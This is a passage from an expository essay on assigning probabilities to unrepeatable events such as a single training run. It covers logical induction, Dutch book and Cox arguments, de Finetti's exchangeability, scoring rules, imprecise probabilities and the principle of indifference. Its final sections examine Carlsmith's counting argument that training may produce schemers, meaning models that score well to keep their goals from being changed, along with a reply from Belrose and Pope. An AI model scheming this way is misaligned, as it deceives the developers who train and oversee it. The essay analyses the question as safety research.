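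Even under fine mixing, the method does not provide the value of θ. Anybody can see that half of the wheel is painted red, and Diaconis and his colleagues had well-understood mechanics and a camera for studying the coin, but the developer has no comparable way to find θ. She gave probability 0.7 to θ = 0.1 and 0.3 to θ = 0.6, which came to 0.25. A colleague who swaps those weights arrives at 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.45. Smoothing their opinions about the seed does not reduce this disagreement, because it is about θ. The method also cannot help with the choice between recipes, because a developer picks a recipe deliberately, and there is no smooth spread of recipes whose details the dynamics could make irrelevant.

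Uncertainty about the starting point can't be the only source of uncertainty about the outcome. Suppose the developer always uses seed 42. The argument about the wheel no longer applies, because it requires a smooth density and her credence is now all on one seed. Yet if she has never run this recipe, learning that the seed is 42 shouldn't move her credence from 1/4, because she still doesn't know what the run will produce from that seed.

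### Doubt about a known program

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer with one input wire and one output wire. Someone who knows exactly which program it runs can still be unsure about the output for two reasons. She may not know the input, perhaps because it depends on a coin toss she didn't see. Or she may not have had time to work out the answer, which is called logical uncertainty. For example, if the program reports whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, she can resolve her uncertainty by calculating the digit, without any new observation.

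If the developer uses seed 42 and deterministic software, her uncertainty about her score is entirely of this kind. So is her uncertainty about θ, because the code and data determine how many of the four billion seeds would succeed. Unlike the gamblers behind the screen, who lack a fact about the paint, she has all the relevant facts on her disk but lacks the computing power to work out the answers.

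Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for uncertainty about the result of a fixed computation. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Suppose a certain digit of π is a 7. That fact follows from the basic truths of arithmetic, so anyone certain of those truths must be certain of the digit too. An ideal Bayesian would know every digit of π and the score of every seed. When the developer tested a snapshot halfway through her run and raised her credence from 1/4 to 1/2, she treated the result as new information, although on deterministic software it already followed from things she knew.

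Ramsey's argument from sure losses has the same problem, because it sets too strict a standard. A bookmaker who has calculated the digit can take money from anyone who hasn't, however sensible that person's odds. Garrabrant and colleagues make the standard usable by requiring only that a reasoner be safe from bookmakers with limited computing time.

### A market in sentences

The standard takes the form of a stock market. Every sentence of a formal language has a share that pays a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the market lists a price for every sentence, and a price of 25 cents represents a credence of 1/4. Meanwhile, a slow process produces theorems, much as mathematicians might add checked proofs to a database.

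The traders are programs. On day n, a trader takes the history of prices and produces orders to buy and sell, using computing time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its orders must change smoothly as prices change. Without that rule, there would be no workable price for the sentence "This sentence's price today is below 50 cents". It would be true at any price below 50 cents, so traders would buy, and false at 50 cents or more, so they would sell. With smooth orders, there is always some price in between at which a trader does neither.

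The value of a trader's holdings on a given day is its cash plus what its shares would be worth, calculated separately for every way of labelling sentences true or false that fits the theorems proved so far. A trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed amount but can rise without limit, so it risks a limited amount for unlimited gains. A market meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no trader of this kind exploits it.

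Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. Until the proof appears, the trader risks 50 cents a day. After that, each new share is a certain gain of 50 cents, so the trader's gains grow without limit. The trader exploits the market, so a logical inductor can't keep that price.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Each day their algorithm combines the orders of a growing pool of traders, with limits on how much each can lose. It then searches for prices at which the pool can gain at most a tiny amount. If any single trader exploited the market, the pool would too, so these prices prevent any trader from exploiting it.

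It follows that every price settles down in the long run, because a trader could profit forever from one that kept swinging between, say, 40 and 60 cents. It also follows that the final prices obey the laws of probability, and that prices reflect patterns before the proofs arrive. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. For large enough n, the claim that it does so on input n will have a price close to a dollar by day n, even if running the program on that input would take far longer.

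When outcomes have no usable pattern, the market price approaches their frequency. If no quick method can predict very remote digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" settles at about 10 cents. The same theorem applies to an idealised version of the developer's problem, in which the sentences are "seed n of this recipe reaches 800", seeds can be any length, and no quick calculation can pick out seeds that succeed more often than the rest. If the overall share of successes is θ, the price of sentence n on day n approaches θ. Unlike the argument about the wheel, this one works for somebody who knows exactly which seed is coming next. But the market's estimate of θ comes from earlier sentences that have been settled, and settling them requires finishing a great many training runs.

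*Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians to work on AI safety, presents logical induction as a way for one program to have degrees of confidence about what an unfamiliar program will do before a proof is available.

The benchmark bet fits this framework well, because "the final snapshot gets at least 800 questions right" is a statement about a computation if the testing procedure is also fixed. "The finished model is a schemer" would become such a statement only if somebody defined scheming in terms of the weights and what the program does with them. A definition would help even if nobody could check whether a particular model met it, since traders can also profit from inconsistent prices on sentences that never pay out. For example, if schemers under that definition provably passed a certain test, the price of "this model is a schemer" could not stay above the price of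 "this model passes the test" in the long run.

### One early price

The developer needs a single number next week, but the guarantees concern prices in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if you change its prices on any finite number of days. They give the example of setting every price to zero on day 23. Traders could make a good profit that day, but it would be limited, and the criterion rules out only unlimited profits.

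There is also no general way to know how long to wait. Suppose a computable rule gave, for every provable sentence and every margin, a day after which the sentence's price would stay within that margin of a dollar. The price of a sentence without a proof eventually stays some distance below a dollar, so for a small enough margin, it would be outside that margin at some point after the day the rule gave. A program could then decide whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof and for such a violation at the same time, since one of them must turn up. But no program can decide this for every sentence, so no such rule exists.

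A training run is an easier case, because it certainly ends and the developer knows a procedure that will settle her sentence. But that procedure is the run itself, and she wanted the odds before paying for it. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical and its convergence bounds poor. If she prices "this run reaches 800" at 25 cents today and her colleague prices it at 90, either price could come from a valid logical inductor in its first days.

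## What separates a good prior from a bad one when nothing is repeated?

The developer's 25% and her colleague's 90% both obey the rules of probability, and both people will update their numbers by Bayes' theorem as evidence comes in. If they could repeat the run many times, the results would soon show whose number was closer. Because they have only one run, they need another way to compare priors, and they could start with the arguments for using probabilities at all.

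### The Dutch book argument

Ramsey's argument from sure losses, which philosophers call the Dutch book argument, works against prices that are too low as well as too high. Suppose a man is willing to buy or sell two tickets at prices he sets. He sets a price of 25 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the model reaches 800, and 65 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it falls short. A bookmaker buys both for 90 cents. Exactly one ticket wins, so the man pays out a dollar and loses ten cents whatever the model scores.

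The converse of Ramsey's argument matters more here. Roughly, if someone's prices obey the rules of probability, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees them a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* credits this result to Lehman and Kemeny, who proved it independently in 1955. The developer's prices of 25 and 75 cents therefore avoid a guaranteed loss, and so do her colleague's prices of 90 and 10 cents.

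Critics doubt that the argument proves even what it claims to. The man could refuse to bet. And if the bookmaker had sold him the tickets instead of buying them, the man would have been certain to gain ten cents, which Alan Hájek calls a "Czech Book". The argument is more convincing as a point about consistency, which is how Ramsey and de Finetti took it. The two tickets together guarantee a dollar, but the man has valued them at 90 cents.

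### Cox's theorem

In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox found a way to justify probability without any betting. E. T. Jaynes, another physicist, later built a philosophy of statistics on it, in which he imagined a robot that reasons sensibly about statements it can't be sure of. Terenin and Draper (2015), in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*, give a modern version with five assumptions:

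- The plausibility of A, given that B is true, is a real number, P(A | B).
- Plausibility is continuous. If a series of statements widens step by step until it amounts to A, their plausibilities rise to that of A.
- P(A and B | C) depends only on P(A | C) and P(B | A and C).
- P(not A | B) depends only on P(A | B).
- The rules still work when we extend them to two independent copies of the same situation.

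Any system that meets all five requirements is ordinary conditional probability, except perhaps for a change of units. For example, a bookmaker who thinks in odds takes the reciprocal to turn the odds for an outcome into the odds against it, while someone who thinks in probabilities subtracts from one. The bookmaker can translate every step into probabilities and back.

The fifth assumption addresses a gap in earlier proofs. In *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, Halpern (2011) built a measure of belief over a finite set of possibilities that meets strong versions of Cox's conditions but cannot be rescaled into a probability. Cox's algebra needs an equation to hold for every combination of values in a range, and a finite set of possibilities provides only finitely many values. According to *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, the usual repair works only with infinitely many possibilities.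 Terenin and Draper note that most correct proofs therefore don't cover a roll of two dice. Their own version does, because it considers what would happen if the event were repeated. This justification of probability for single events therefore relies on imaginary repetition.

Cox's theorem governs how the developer combines probabilities. If she gives reaching 800 a probability of 0.25, and passing a safety test given that score a probability of 0.8, then she must give both together 0.2. The theorem doesn't supply the 0.25 or the 0.8. Jaynes also required that reasoners who know the same things assign the same probabilities, which would mean that the developer and her colleague can't both be right if they have the same information. But this requirement doesn't determine which probability they should share. For that, Jaynes needed a further rule for turning information into a prior. The oldest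 such rule is the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when nothing known favours one of them.

### Exchangeable runs

De Finetti was content to leave the prior to the person. He explained why reasonable people nevertheless learn from frequencies by appealing to a judgement about order. Suppose the developer imagines a series of runs of her recipe, each with a fresh random seed. If she thinks "success, failure, failure" is exactly as probable as "failure, success, failure", and likewise for every other reordering of every series, the runs are exchangeable for her.

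De Finetti proved that this judgement has a strong consequence. If an endless series is exchangeable, then the probability of any particular series of n runs with s successes has the form

P(series) = ∫₀¹ θˢ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ p(θ) dθ

where p is a density over the numbers from 0 to 1 (it may also include lumps of probability at single values). Her opinions are the same as if each run succeeded independently with an unknown probability θ, and p described her uncertainty about θ. *Redesigning quantum theory* (2026) stresses the "as if", because for a subjectivist like de Finetti there are no unknown probabilities, only beliefs. What takes their place is a frequency. As *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) explains, someone with exchangeable beliefs must be certain that the share of successes will settle down to some limit. For training runs, that limit is the seed fraction. A person who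 finds talk of chances meaningless therefore ends up doing the same arithmetic as one who believes in them.

The series has to be infinite, or at least extendable without limit. Suppose a box contains two seeds, exactly one of which succeeds, and the developer runs both in random order. Each order has probability ½, so the runs are exchangeable. But no density over θ gives this result, because θ would have to be 0 to rule out two successes and also 1 to rule out two failures. *Connecting classical finite exchangeability to quantum theory* (2023) discusses such cases, some of which de Finetti already knew. With four billion seeds to draw from, the discrepancy is negligible.

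*Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026) uses the theorem to defend subjectivism against the charge that it permits any belief. A person who starts from beliefs alone still gets frequencies that converge, and can see that the convergence comes from assuming exchangeability. But according to *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (2016), de Finetti didn't regard exchangeability as a requirement of rationality.

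He also studied a weaker judgement, partial exchangeability, for cases that are similar but not alike. Next week's recipe resembles the developer's last three, but she wouldn't treat the four runs as interchangeable. She could treat runs as exchangeable within each recipe, give every recipe its own θ, and adopt a joint prior over all the θs. A success with an old recipe then raises her probability for the new one if the prior makes their θs positively correlated, but has no effect if it makes them independent. When she runs each recipe only once, this joint prior almost entirely determines how much she learns from one recipe about the next.

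### Two priors with the same average

The beta distributions are a convenient family of priors for θ. The density of Beta(a, b) is proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹, and its average is a/(a + b). A success adds one to a and a failure adds one to b, so after s successes in n runs the probability that the next run succeeds is

(a + s) / (a + b + n)

Suppose one forecaster has the prior Beta(1, 1), which is flat, so every value of θ is equally likely. Another has Beta(0.1, 0.1), which is U-shaped. The U-shaped prior puts about three quarters of its probability on values of θ below 0.05 or above 0.95, compared with one tenth for the flat prior.

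| Results so far | Next run succeeds, from Beta(1, 1) | Next run succeeds, from Beta(0.1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 success in 1 run | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 10 successes in 10 runs | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 30 successes in 100 runs | 0.304 | 0.300 |

The two forecasters, like the three people earlier who all gave even odds, disagree only about later runs. After one success, the forecaster with the flat prior gives a second run a 2/3 chance of success, and the other gives it 11/12. The forecaster with the flat prior needs ten successes in a row to become that confident.

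Dimitrov's *The Art of Probability Assignment* (2019) shows that, for any prior over θ, the probability of a second success after a first is the average of θ² divided by the average of θ. This equals the original probability plus the variance of θ divided by that probability. The variance therefore determines how much a first success raises the probability of a second, although it doesn't affect the probability that the first run succeeds.

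That spread reflects the forecaster's belief about path dependence, the degree to which small early differences between runs lead to different finished models. The forecaster with the U-shaped prior thinks the seed hardly affects the outcome, so after a first success she gives only a 1/12 chance that a second run will fail. The forecaster with the flat prior gives a 1/3 chance. If the two runs differ, the likelihood ratio is 4 in favour of the flat prior.

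A developer who can afford only one run can still ask her forecasters how likely a repeat would be to succeed if the first run did. A forecaster who says "50%, and 92% for a repeat if the first succeeds" tells her much more than one who says only "50%".

No amount of data can change some of the assumptions in a prior. Both of these priors give zero probability to every run in an endless series succeeding, even after a million successes, because a smooth density gives no probability to the single point θ = 1. They also give zero probability to the claim that a recipe never produces a schemer. Anyone who wants to be able to learn that θ is exactly 0 has to give that value a positive probability from the start.

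### When opinions converge

In the last row of the table, the two forecasters almost agree again. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a very general result of this kind in 1962. Let P and Q be two people's probabilities for an endless series of observations, and suppose that whenever P gives an event probability zero, Q does too. Then the person who holds Q should be certain that, as both people condition on the same data, the largest gap between their probabilities for any future event will shrink to zero. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) emphasises that this is a strong result because it covers all future events, not just the next toss of a coin.

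*Merging and testing opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) examines the conditions. The condition about zeros is essentially necessary. If a colleague is certain that the recipe can never reach 800, the theorem gives no reason to expect him and the developer to converge. The probabilities must also be countably additive, meaning that the probability that one of infinitely many separate possibilities occurs is the sum of their individual probabilities. Some systems of subjective probability don't require this, and in them two people with compatible opinions can go on disagreeing forever.

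Forecasters with different priors converge only after a long series of observations, and the developer has to decide before the first one. Subjectivists often cite this convergence to show that the choice of prior is harmless, but it comes too late for the developer's decision. A little data can even increase disagreement. The two forecasters in the table gave the same probability before the first run and were 25 percentage points apart after it.

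Even an endless series of test results might not settle a disagreement about scheming. Suppose schemers and honest models would give the same answers on every test. If one person thinks 1% of runs produce schemers, another thinks 50% do, and they agree about everything else, they will assign the same probability to every possible series of test results. Their opinions about the observations have already merged in the theorem's sense, but their disagreement about schemers can last forever.

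### Keeping score

We can also compare priors by looking at the people who hold them. A forecaster who never faces the same question twice may still answer hundreds of different ones, and a scoring rule can grade all her answers on the same scale.

A common choice is the Brier score, the squared distance between the stated probability and what happened, counting 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Lower is better. If the developer says 0.25 and the model reaches 800, she scores 0.75² = 0.5625. If it falls short, she scores 0.25² = 0.0625. Let b be her real credence and p the number she announces. By her own lights, she should expect a score of

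b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p² = (p − b)² + b(1 − b)

She can't change b(1 − b), so she does best by making the other term zero, which means announcing p = b. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. If b = 0.25, she expects a score of 0.1875 when she announces 0.25, and a score of 0.25 when she announces 0 or 0.5.

Some natural-looking scoring rules are improper, meaning that a forecaster can lower her expected penalty by misreporting her probability. If the penalty were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, without squaring, a forecaster who believed the probability was 0.25 would expect a penalty of 0.375 for reporting it honestly and only 0.25 for reporting 0. Forecasters would learn to round every probability to 0 or 1.

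Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record on whether the sun will rise is unimpressive, so we have to compare forecasters on the same questions. We can also check a forecaster's calibration, which means that about a quarter of the events she gave 25% should happen. If she has made 40 such forecasts, about ten should come true, though seven or thirteen wouldn't be suspicious. Calibration isn't enough by itself, because a person can achieve it by giving the overall frequency every time.

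Metaculus ran a tournament of this kind in spring 2026, with questions such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. Ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasters answered the same 99 questions. The AI team finished 1.25 points per question behind the professionals, with a 95% interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. In the second quarter of 2025, on 93 questions, it had finished 20.03 points behind, and the professionals were ahead across the whole 95% interval.

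The summer round was even closer. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by 0.26 points, a gap that two equally good teams would equal or exceed in about 94% of such contests.

About a hundred unrelated questions, none of them repeated, were enough to reveal a large difference in skill, but too few to rank two teams of similar skill. So even probabilities for one-off events can be criticized. A developer choosing between probabilities of 25% and 90% for her benchmark score has good reason to prefer the one from the person with the better record on past benchmarks.

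Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that tournament questions are necessarily short-term, which limits what a good record shows. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the point stands. Pomatto and colleagues consider a tester who allows any opinion that Leonard Savage's axioms for rational choice allow, including those that aren't countably additive. They prove that for any test an honest expert would probably pass, a forecaster who knows nothing and cares only about his reputation can randomize his announcements so that he will probably pass too, whatever happens. The tester can expose him only by restricting which opinions are allowed, and requiring countable additivity is enough.

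### Questions that never resolve

Forecasters can be scored only on questions that somebody can settle, and Metaculus left annulled questions out of its comparison. Answers about scheming may never be scorable, so a forecaster could have an excellent record and still be hopeless on motives. To trust her on scheming, the developer must judge that her skill carries over from questions that resolve to questions about motives, and that judgement is itself an untestable prior.

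A forecaster could replace the question of whether the model is a schemer with one that does resolve, such as "Will the testers report that the model is a schemer within a year?" But her answer would then also depend on how likely she thinks the testers are to catch a schemer. If the testers never raise a false alarm, a forecaster who gives scheming a 10% chance and thinks they would catch a fifth of schemers should answer 2%, and so should one who gives scheming a 20% chance and thinks they would catch a tenth. The two will receive the same score whatever the testers report, although one thinks scheming is twice as likely as the other does.

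### Ranges instead of numbers

Perhaps the developer shouldn't have a single number if so little supports one. The statistician Peter Walley argued in a 1991 book that with little or no information, we can't expect reasoning to produce a single reasonable answer. He and others represent belief by a set of probability functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have a precise opinion. If the members' probabilities for reaching 800 run from 0.1 to 0.8, the developer might buy a ticket that pays one dollar if the run reaches 800 for less than 10 cents, sell one for more than 80 cents, and decline to trade at prices in between.

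One argument for using a set of probabilities is that a single number doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Someone who has seen a coin land heads in about half of a hundred tosses gives heads a probability of ½. Someone who knows nothing about the coin might give the same number. With sets, the second person can use the whole range from 0 to 1 instead. In an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, a man on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to believe that there is one correct probability that the next object will be toothpaste.

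Defenders of precise probabilities reply that the coins differ in how much new evidence would change people's minds. Another head would barely change the estimate of the person who has seen a hundred tosses, but would change the other person's a lot. The two beta priors differed in the same way. This is a good reply, but it doesn't explain why many people would rather bet on the familiar coin now. It also relies on further evidence, which the developer won't have if she never sees the outcome.

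Elga nevertheless criticizes the use of sets. Suppose the developer, with her range of 0.1 to 0.8, is offered a bet that wins $15 if the model reaches 800 and loses $10 if it doesn't. The bet looks bad at 0.1, so she may refuse it. She is then offered the reverse bet, which wins $15 if the model falls short and loses $10 if it reaches 800. This one looks bad at 0.8, so she may refuse it too, even though taking both bets would have guaranteed her $5. Anyone with a precise probability would have taken at least one. She could decide to consider the bets together, but Elga thinks that someone who cares only about money shouldn't let a past offer affect her view of the present one.

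Sets of probabilities can also widen as evidence comes in, an effect called dilation. Say her range for scheming is 0.1 to 0.9, and a colleague tosses a fair coin, so her probability for heads is exactly ½. Somebody who knows both facts tells her only whether "heads" and "the model is a schemer" have the same truth value. If they do, the coin landed heads if and only if the model is a schemer, so her range for heads becomes 0.1 to 0.9. If they don't, it landed heads if and only if the model is not a schemer, and the range is again 0.1 to 0.9. She could therefore have predicted the wider range before hearing the answer. According to the abstract of Pedersen and Wheeler's *Demystifying Dilation* (2014) on PhilArchive, critics regard the effect as pathological, while others blame Bayesian updating. It seems less absurd given that the message links the coin to something she knows almost nothing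 about.

The objection that matters most for training runs is what Lyon (2017) calls the inductive learning problem. Suppose the developer, to be completely open-minded, includes every beta prior in her set. Her probability of success on the first run then ranges over everything between 0 and 1. After 30 successes in 100 runs, the range for the next run is the same, because for any value between 0 and 1, some prior in the set is so concentrated near it that 100 runs barely change it. If she admits only priors with a + b = 2, the range after 100 runs narrows to about 0.29 to 0.31. But a + b determines how fast she learns, and choosing a different sum would give a different range.

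A range for the probability of scheming, such as 1% to 20%, needs as much defence as a single number, because the person who sets it has to explain why it excludes 0.1% and 50%. The range also doesn't settle whether to go ahead if the run would be worth the risk at 1% but not at 20%. She could act on the worst figure in the range, as safety engineers do when they adopt a cautious prior, but the decision would then depend entirely on where she had set the upper limit.

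## Can counting the possible outcomes supply the odds?

The economist John Maynard Keynes named the principle of indifference. *Ignorance and Equiprobability* (Odegard, 2010) quotes his version, in which alternatives are equally probable relative to our knowledge if we know of no reason to assert one rather than another. If the rule worked for a training run, the developer and her colleague could agree on a probability without repeating the run.

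They would first have to agree on a list, though. Here are three for the benchmark with 1,000 questions:

| Equally probable items | Probability of reaching 800 |
|---|---|
| "Reaches 800" and "falls short" | 1/2 |
| The 1,001 possible scores | 201/1,001, or about 1/5 |
| The 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns of right and wrong answers | about 1 in 10⁸⁵ |

Somebody who knew nothing about language models could defend any of these lists.

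### Bertrand's chord

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand made this difficulty famous in the late 1880s with a geometry problem. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. If someone picks a random chord, meaning a straight line between two points of the circle, what is the probability that it is longer than the triangle's sides?

Each side of the triangle lies half a radius from the centre at its closest point. A chord is therefore longer than a side if its midpoint is less than half a radius from the centre. Bertrand gave three answers:

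- Choose both ends of the chord at random on the circle, and turn the triangle so that one corner sits at the first end. The chord is longer than a side if its second end falls on the arc between the other two corners. That arc is a third of the circle, so the probability is 1/3.
- Choose a random point along a radius, and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius. The chord is longer than a side if the point is in the inner half of the radius, so the probability is 1/2.
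- Choose the midpoint of the chord at random from the whole area of the circle. The chord is longer than a side if the midpoint falls in an inner circle of half the radius. That circle has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

Bertrand concluded that the question was badly posed. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) argues that indifference requires only that the distribution of chords stay the same when the circle is rotated, and that for any number from 0 to 1, some distribution meets this requirement and gives that number as the answer.

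### Indifference between problems

Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, argued that Bertrand was too quick to conclude that his question had no definite answer. He imagined someone tossing long straws onto a circle on the floor. Bertrand's question doesn't specify the circle's size or exact position, so if it has a definite answer, that answer must be the same for a slightly smaller circle or one a little to the side.

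Start with size. Let G(x) be the probability that a chord's midpoint lies within x radii of the centre, so that the answer to Bertrand's question is G(½). Now draw a smaller circle around the same centre, with a radius a times as long. A straw crosses the smaller circle if its midpoint falls inside, which has probability G(a). Among the straws that do cross it, the midpoints must be spread over the small circle in the same way as all the midpoints are spread over the large one. Hence

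G(ax) = G(a) · G(x)

The solutions have the form G(x) = x^q for some positive q, and the answer to Bertrand's question is (½)^q. Choosing a point along a radius corresponds to q = 1, and choosing a midpoint from the area corresponds to q = 2. Choosing two endpoints on the circle doesn't fit the formula for any q. If the straws crossing one circle had that distribution, the straws crossing a smaller circle inside it would not.

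Requiring that the circle's position not matter fixes the value of q. The probability density for a straw's distance x from the centre is proportional to x^(q−1). Moving the circle sideways changes each straw's distance, and the density keeps its form under every such shift only if it is constant. So q must be 1, and the answer is 1/2.

Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, tested this by standing over a five-inch circle and tossing broom straws at it. The chord lengths from 128 successful tosses closely fitted the predicted distribution. Jaynes's explanation resembles the argument about the roulette wheel. He argued that a person who can't be sure of hitting the circle surely lacks the skill to produce different patterns of chords on two adjacent circles, but he accepted that a precise machine could produce any pattern it was built for.

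He concluded more generally that we should be indifferent between problems rather than between events. If our state of knowledge is the same in two problems, we should assign the same probabilities in both. Every detail a problem leaves unspecified therefore restricts the answer.

Drory (2015) argues in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* that the symmetries behind this repair can lead to any of Bertrand's three answers, depending on how one imagines the chords being produced. Jaynes's derivation depended on producing them with straws. Someone who instead spins a pointer twice to pick two points on the rim can do the same on a circle of any size in any place, and the probability will be 1/3 each time.

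Jaynes himself did not know how to apply the method to a puzzle that von Mises had discussed. A mixture of wine and water is at least half wine. What is the probability that it is at least three-quarters wine? If every share of wine from 1/2 to 1 is equally probable, the answer is 1/2. If every ratio of water to wine from 0 to 1 is equally probable, the answer is 1/3, because three-quarters wine means a ratio of 1 to 3. Jaynes suspected that the puzzle leaves so much unspecified that no distribution can satisfy all the resulting restrictions.

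### Maximum entropy

His other rule covers cases in which we know something, but not enough to fix the probabilities. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

In *Prior Probabilities*, Jaynes (1968) recommends the distribution with the highest entropy among those that agree with what we know. If we know only the list of possibilities, this rule gives each the same probability, as the principle of indifference does.

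Predictive Science Lab's *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables* sets out his best-known example, from lectures he gave in 1962. Somebody has tossed a die many times and tells us only that it showed 4.5 spots on average, instead of the 3.5 we would expect from a fair die. What probability should we give each face on the next toss? Many distributions have an average of 4.5. A die that shows four spots half the time and five spots the other half would do, but its entropy is only 1 bit. Calculus shows that the distribution with the highest entropy has the form pᵢ = c · tⁱ, where the average determines t and the probabilities must add up to 1. Here t is about 1.45, so each face is about 1.45 times as probable as the one with a spot fewer:

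| Spots | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

Its entropy is about 2.33 bits, compared with 2.58 for a fair die.

The rule is a form of counting. About 2^(NH) sequences of N tosses show the faces in given proportions, so in a long series nearly all the sequences that average 4.5 have proportions close to those in the table. Anyone who considers these sequences equally probable will therefore expect those proportions. If the die shows only fours and fives, the prediction was wrong, but Jaynes thought the rule was most useful in such cases, because the mismatch shows that something else about the die is constraining the results.

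The maximum entropy rule needs a list of possibilities to start from. Jaynes admitted that on a continuous scale the result depends on which quantity one uses, as it does with wine and water, and he relied on his symmetry arguments to choose among them. With no further information, the rule assigns a probability of 1/2 each to "schemer" and "not a schemer".

### Can a probability express ignorance?

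The philosopher John Norton thinks no way of listing the outcomes could fix this. In *Ignorance and Indifference* (2008), he argues that no probability distribution can represent complete ignorance, because someone completely ignorant about an outcome should believe in it to the same degree as in each of its parts. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (Benétreau-Dupin, 2018) lists Norton's requirements for representing ignorance, including that someone ignorant about a statement is equally ignorant about its negation.

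Probabilities can't always give the same value to claims about which someone is equally ignorant. Suppose someone knows nothing about the developer's model and has the same degree of belief, I, in "it scores in the 600s", "it scores in the 700s" and "it scores in the 600s or 700s". If I is a probability, then I = I + I, so I must be 0. But she is just as ignorant about whether the model will score outside the 600s, so her degree of belief in that should also be I. Then I = 1 − I, so I must be ½.

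Benétreau-Dupin proposes sets of probabilities as a remedy, but this brings back the problem with learning from data that Lyon described. Norton's argument also doesn't establish what odds the developer should bet at, but it shows that if she gives scheming a probability of 1/2 because she has no idea, she is claiming more than she knows. For instance, that probability commits her to betting at odds of 3 to 1 against getting both scheming and heads on a fair coin.

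### Counting schemers

Carlsmith's report on scheming sets out a counting argument about the motives of models that would earn a high reward in training. Suppose the developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, the stretch of activity that the reward covers. A model that shares their aim has to value gold coins in the episode, one that pursues reward for its own sake has to value reward in the episode, and one with a slightly wrong goal has to value something very closely correlated with the coins. A schemer can value almost anything beyond the episode, as long as performing well now helps it get what it wants later. In this sense there are more possible schemers than non-schemers, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

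The argument assumes that scheming is a good strategy for such a model, for example because scoring well can prevent training from changing the model's goal. It is also more careful than the general worry that most possible goals are bad, which would equally imply that nobody could build a car, because most arrangements of car parts are not cars. Carlsmith grants that training will find a model that performs well and asks which high-performing model it will find.

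Carlsmith calls the direct inference from "there are more schemers" to "training probably selects a schemer" the strict counting argument, and he does not endorse it. The natural reading assumes that training is equally likely to pick any individual model. He doubts this, because schemers and non-schemers differ in ways that may affect which models training selects. The result also depends on how the possibilities are listed. Carlsmith sorts the well-performing models into four classes: schemers, models that share the developers' aim, models that pursue reward, and models with a slightly wrong goal. The probability of scheming is 1/4 if the four classes are equally likely, but nearly 1 if all individual goals are equally likely.

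He compares the choice to guessing where a man named Bob went for dinner. If there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one but Bob prefers Mexican food, he may well have gone to a Mexican restaurant. If we don't know what Bob prefers, the number of restaurants still seems to matter somewhat, though it is tempting to spread our probability over the cuisines instead.

Even if schemer-like goals vastly outnumber other goals, that might matter little. Suppose there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, a figure that Carlsmith made up. If each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of remaining goals, a hundred steps could cancel that advantage. Training the small Pythia models took 143,000 steps. But those hundred steps would have to favour non-schemers, and under the counting argument both kinds of model earn high reward. The preference for non-schemers would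 therefore have to come from small differences in reward or from something else, such as the extra computation that scheming takes.

Carlsmith gives weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be lots of ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn a high reward, so without a strong reason to think that training avoids schemers, the possibility deserves substantial weight. He calls this argument unprincipled and informal, and wonders whether it moves him partly because people around him take scheming seriously. But the argument still depends partly on the count, because many different goals could lead to scheming. A model with the odd goal of getting raises for the laboratory's staff could also play along in training, but Carlsmith would not give that possibility much weight just because nobody had ruled it out.

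### A parallel argument about overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with an argument that has the same form but a false conclusion. A network overfits if it does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. The argument is that a network has to compute a fairly specific function to generalise, whereas an overfitting network can do almost anything on new examples. There are therefore more overfitting networks than generalising ones, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a network that overfits.

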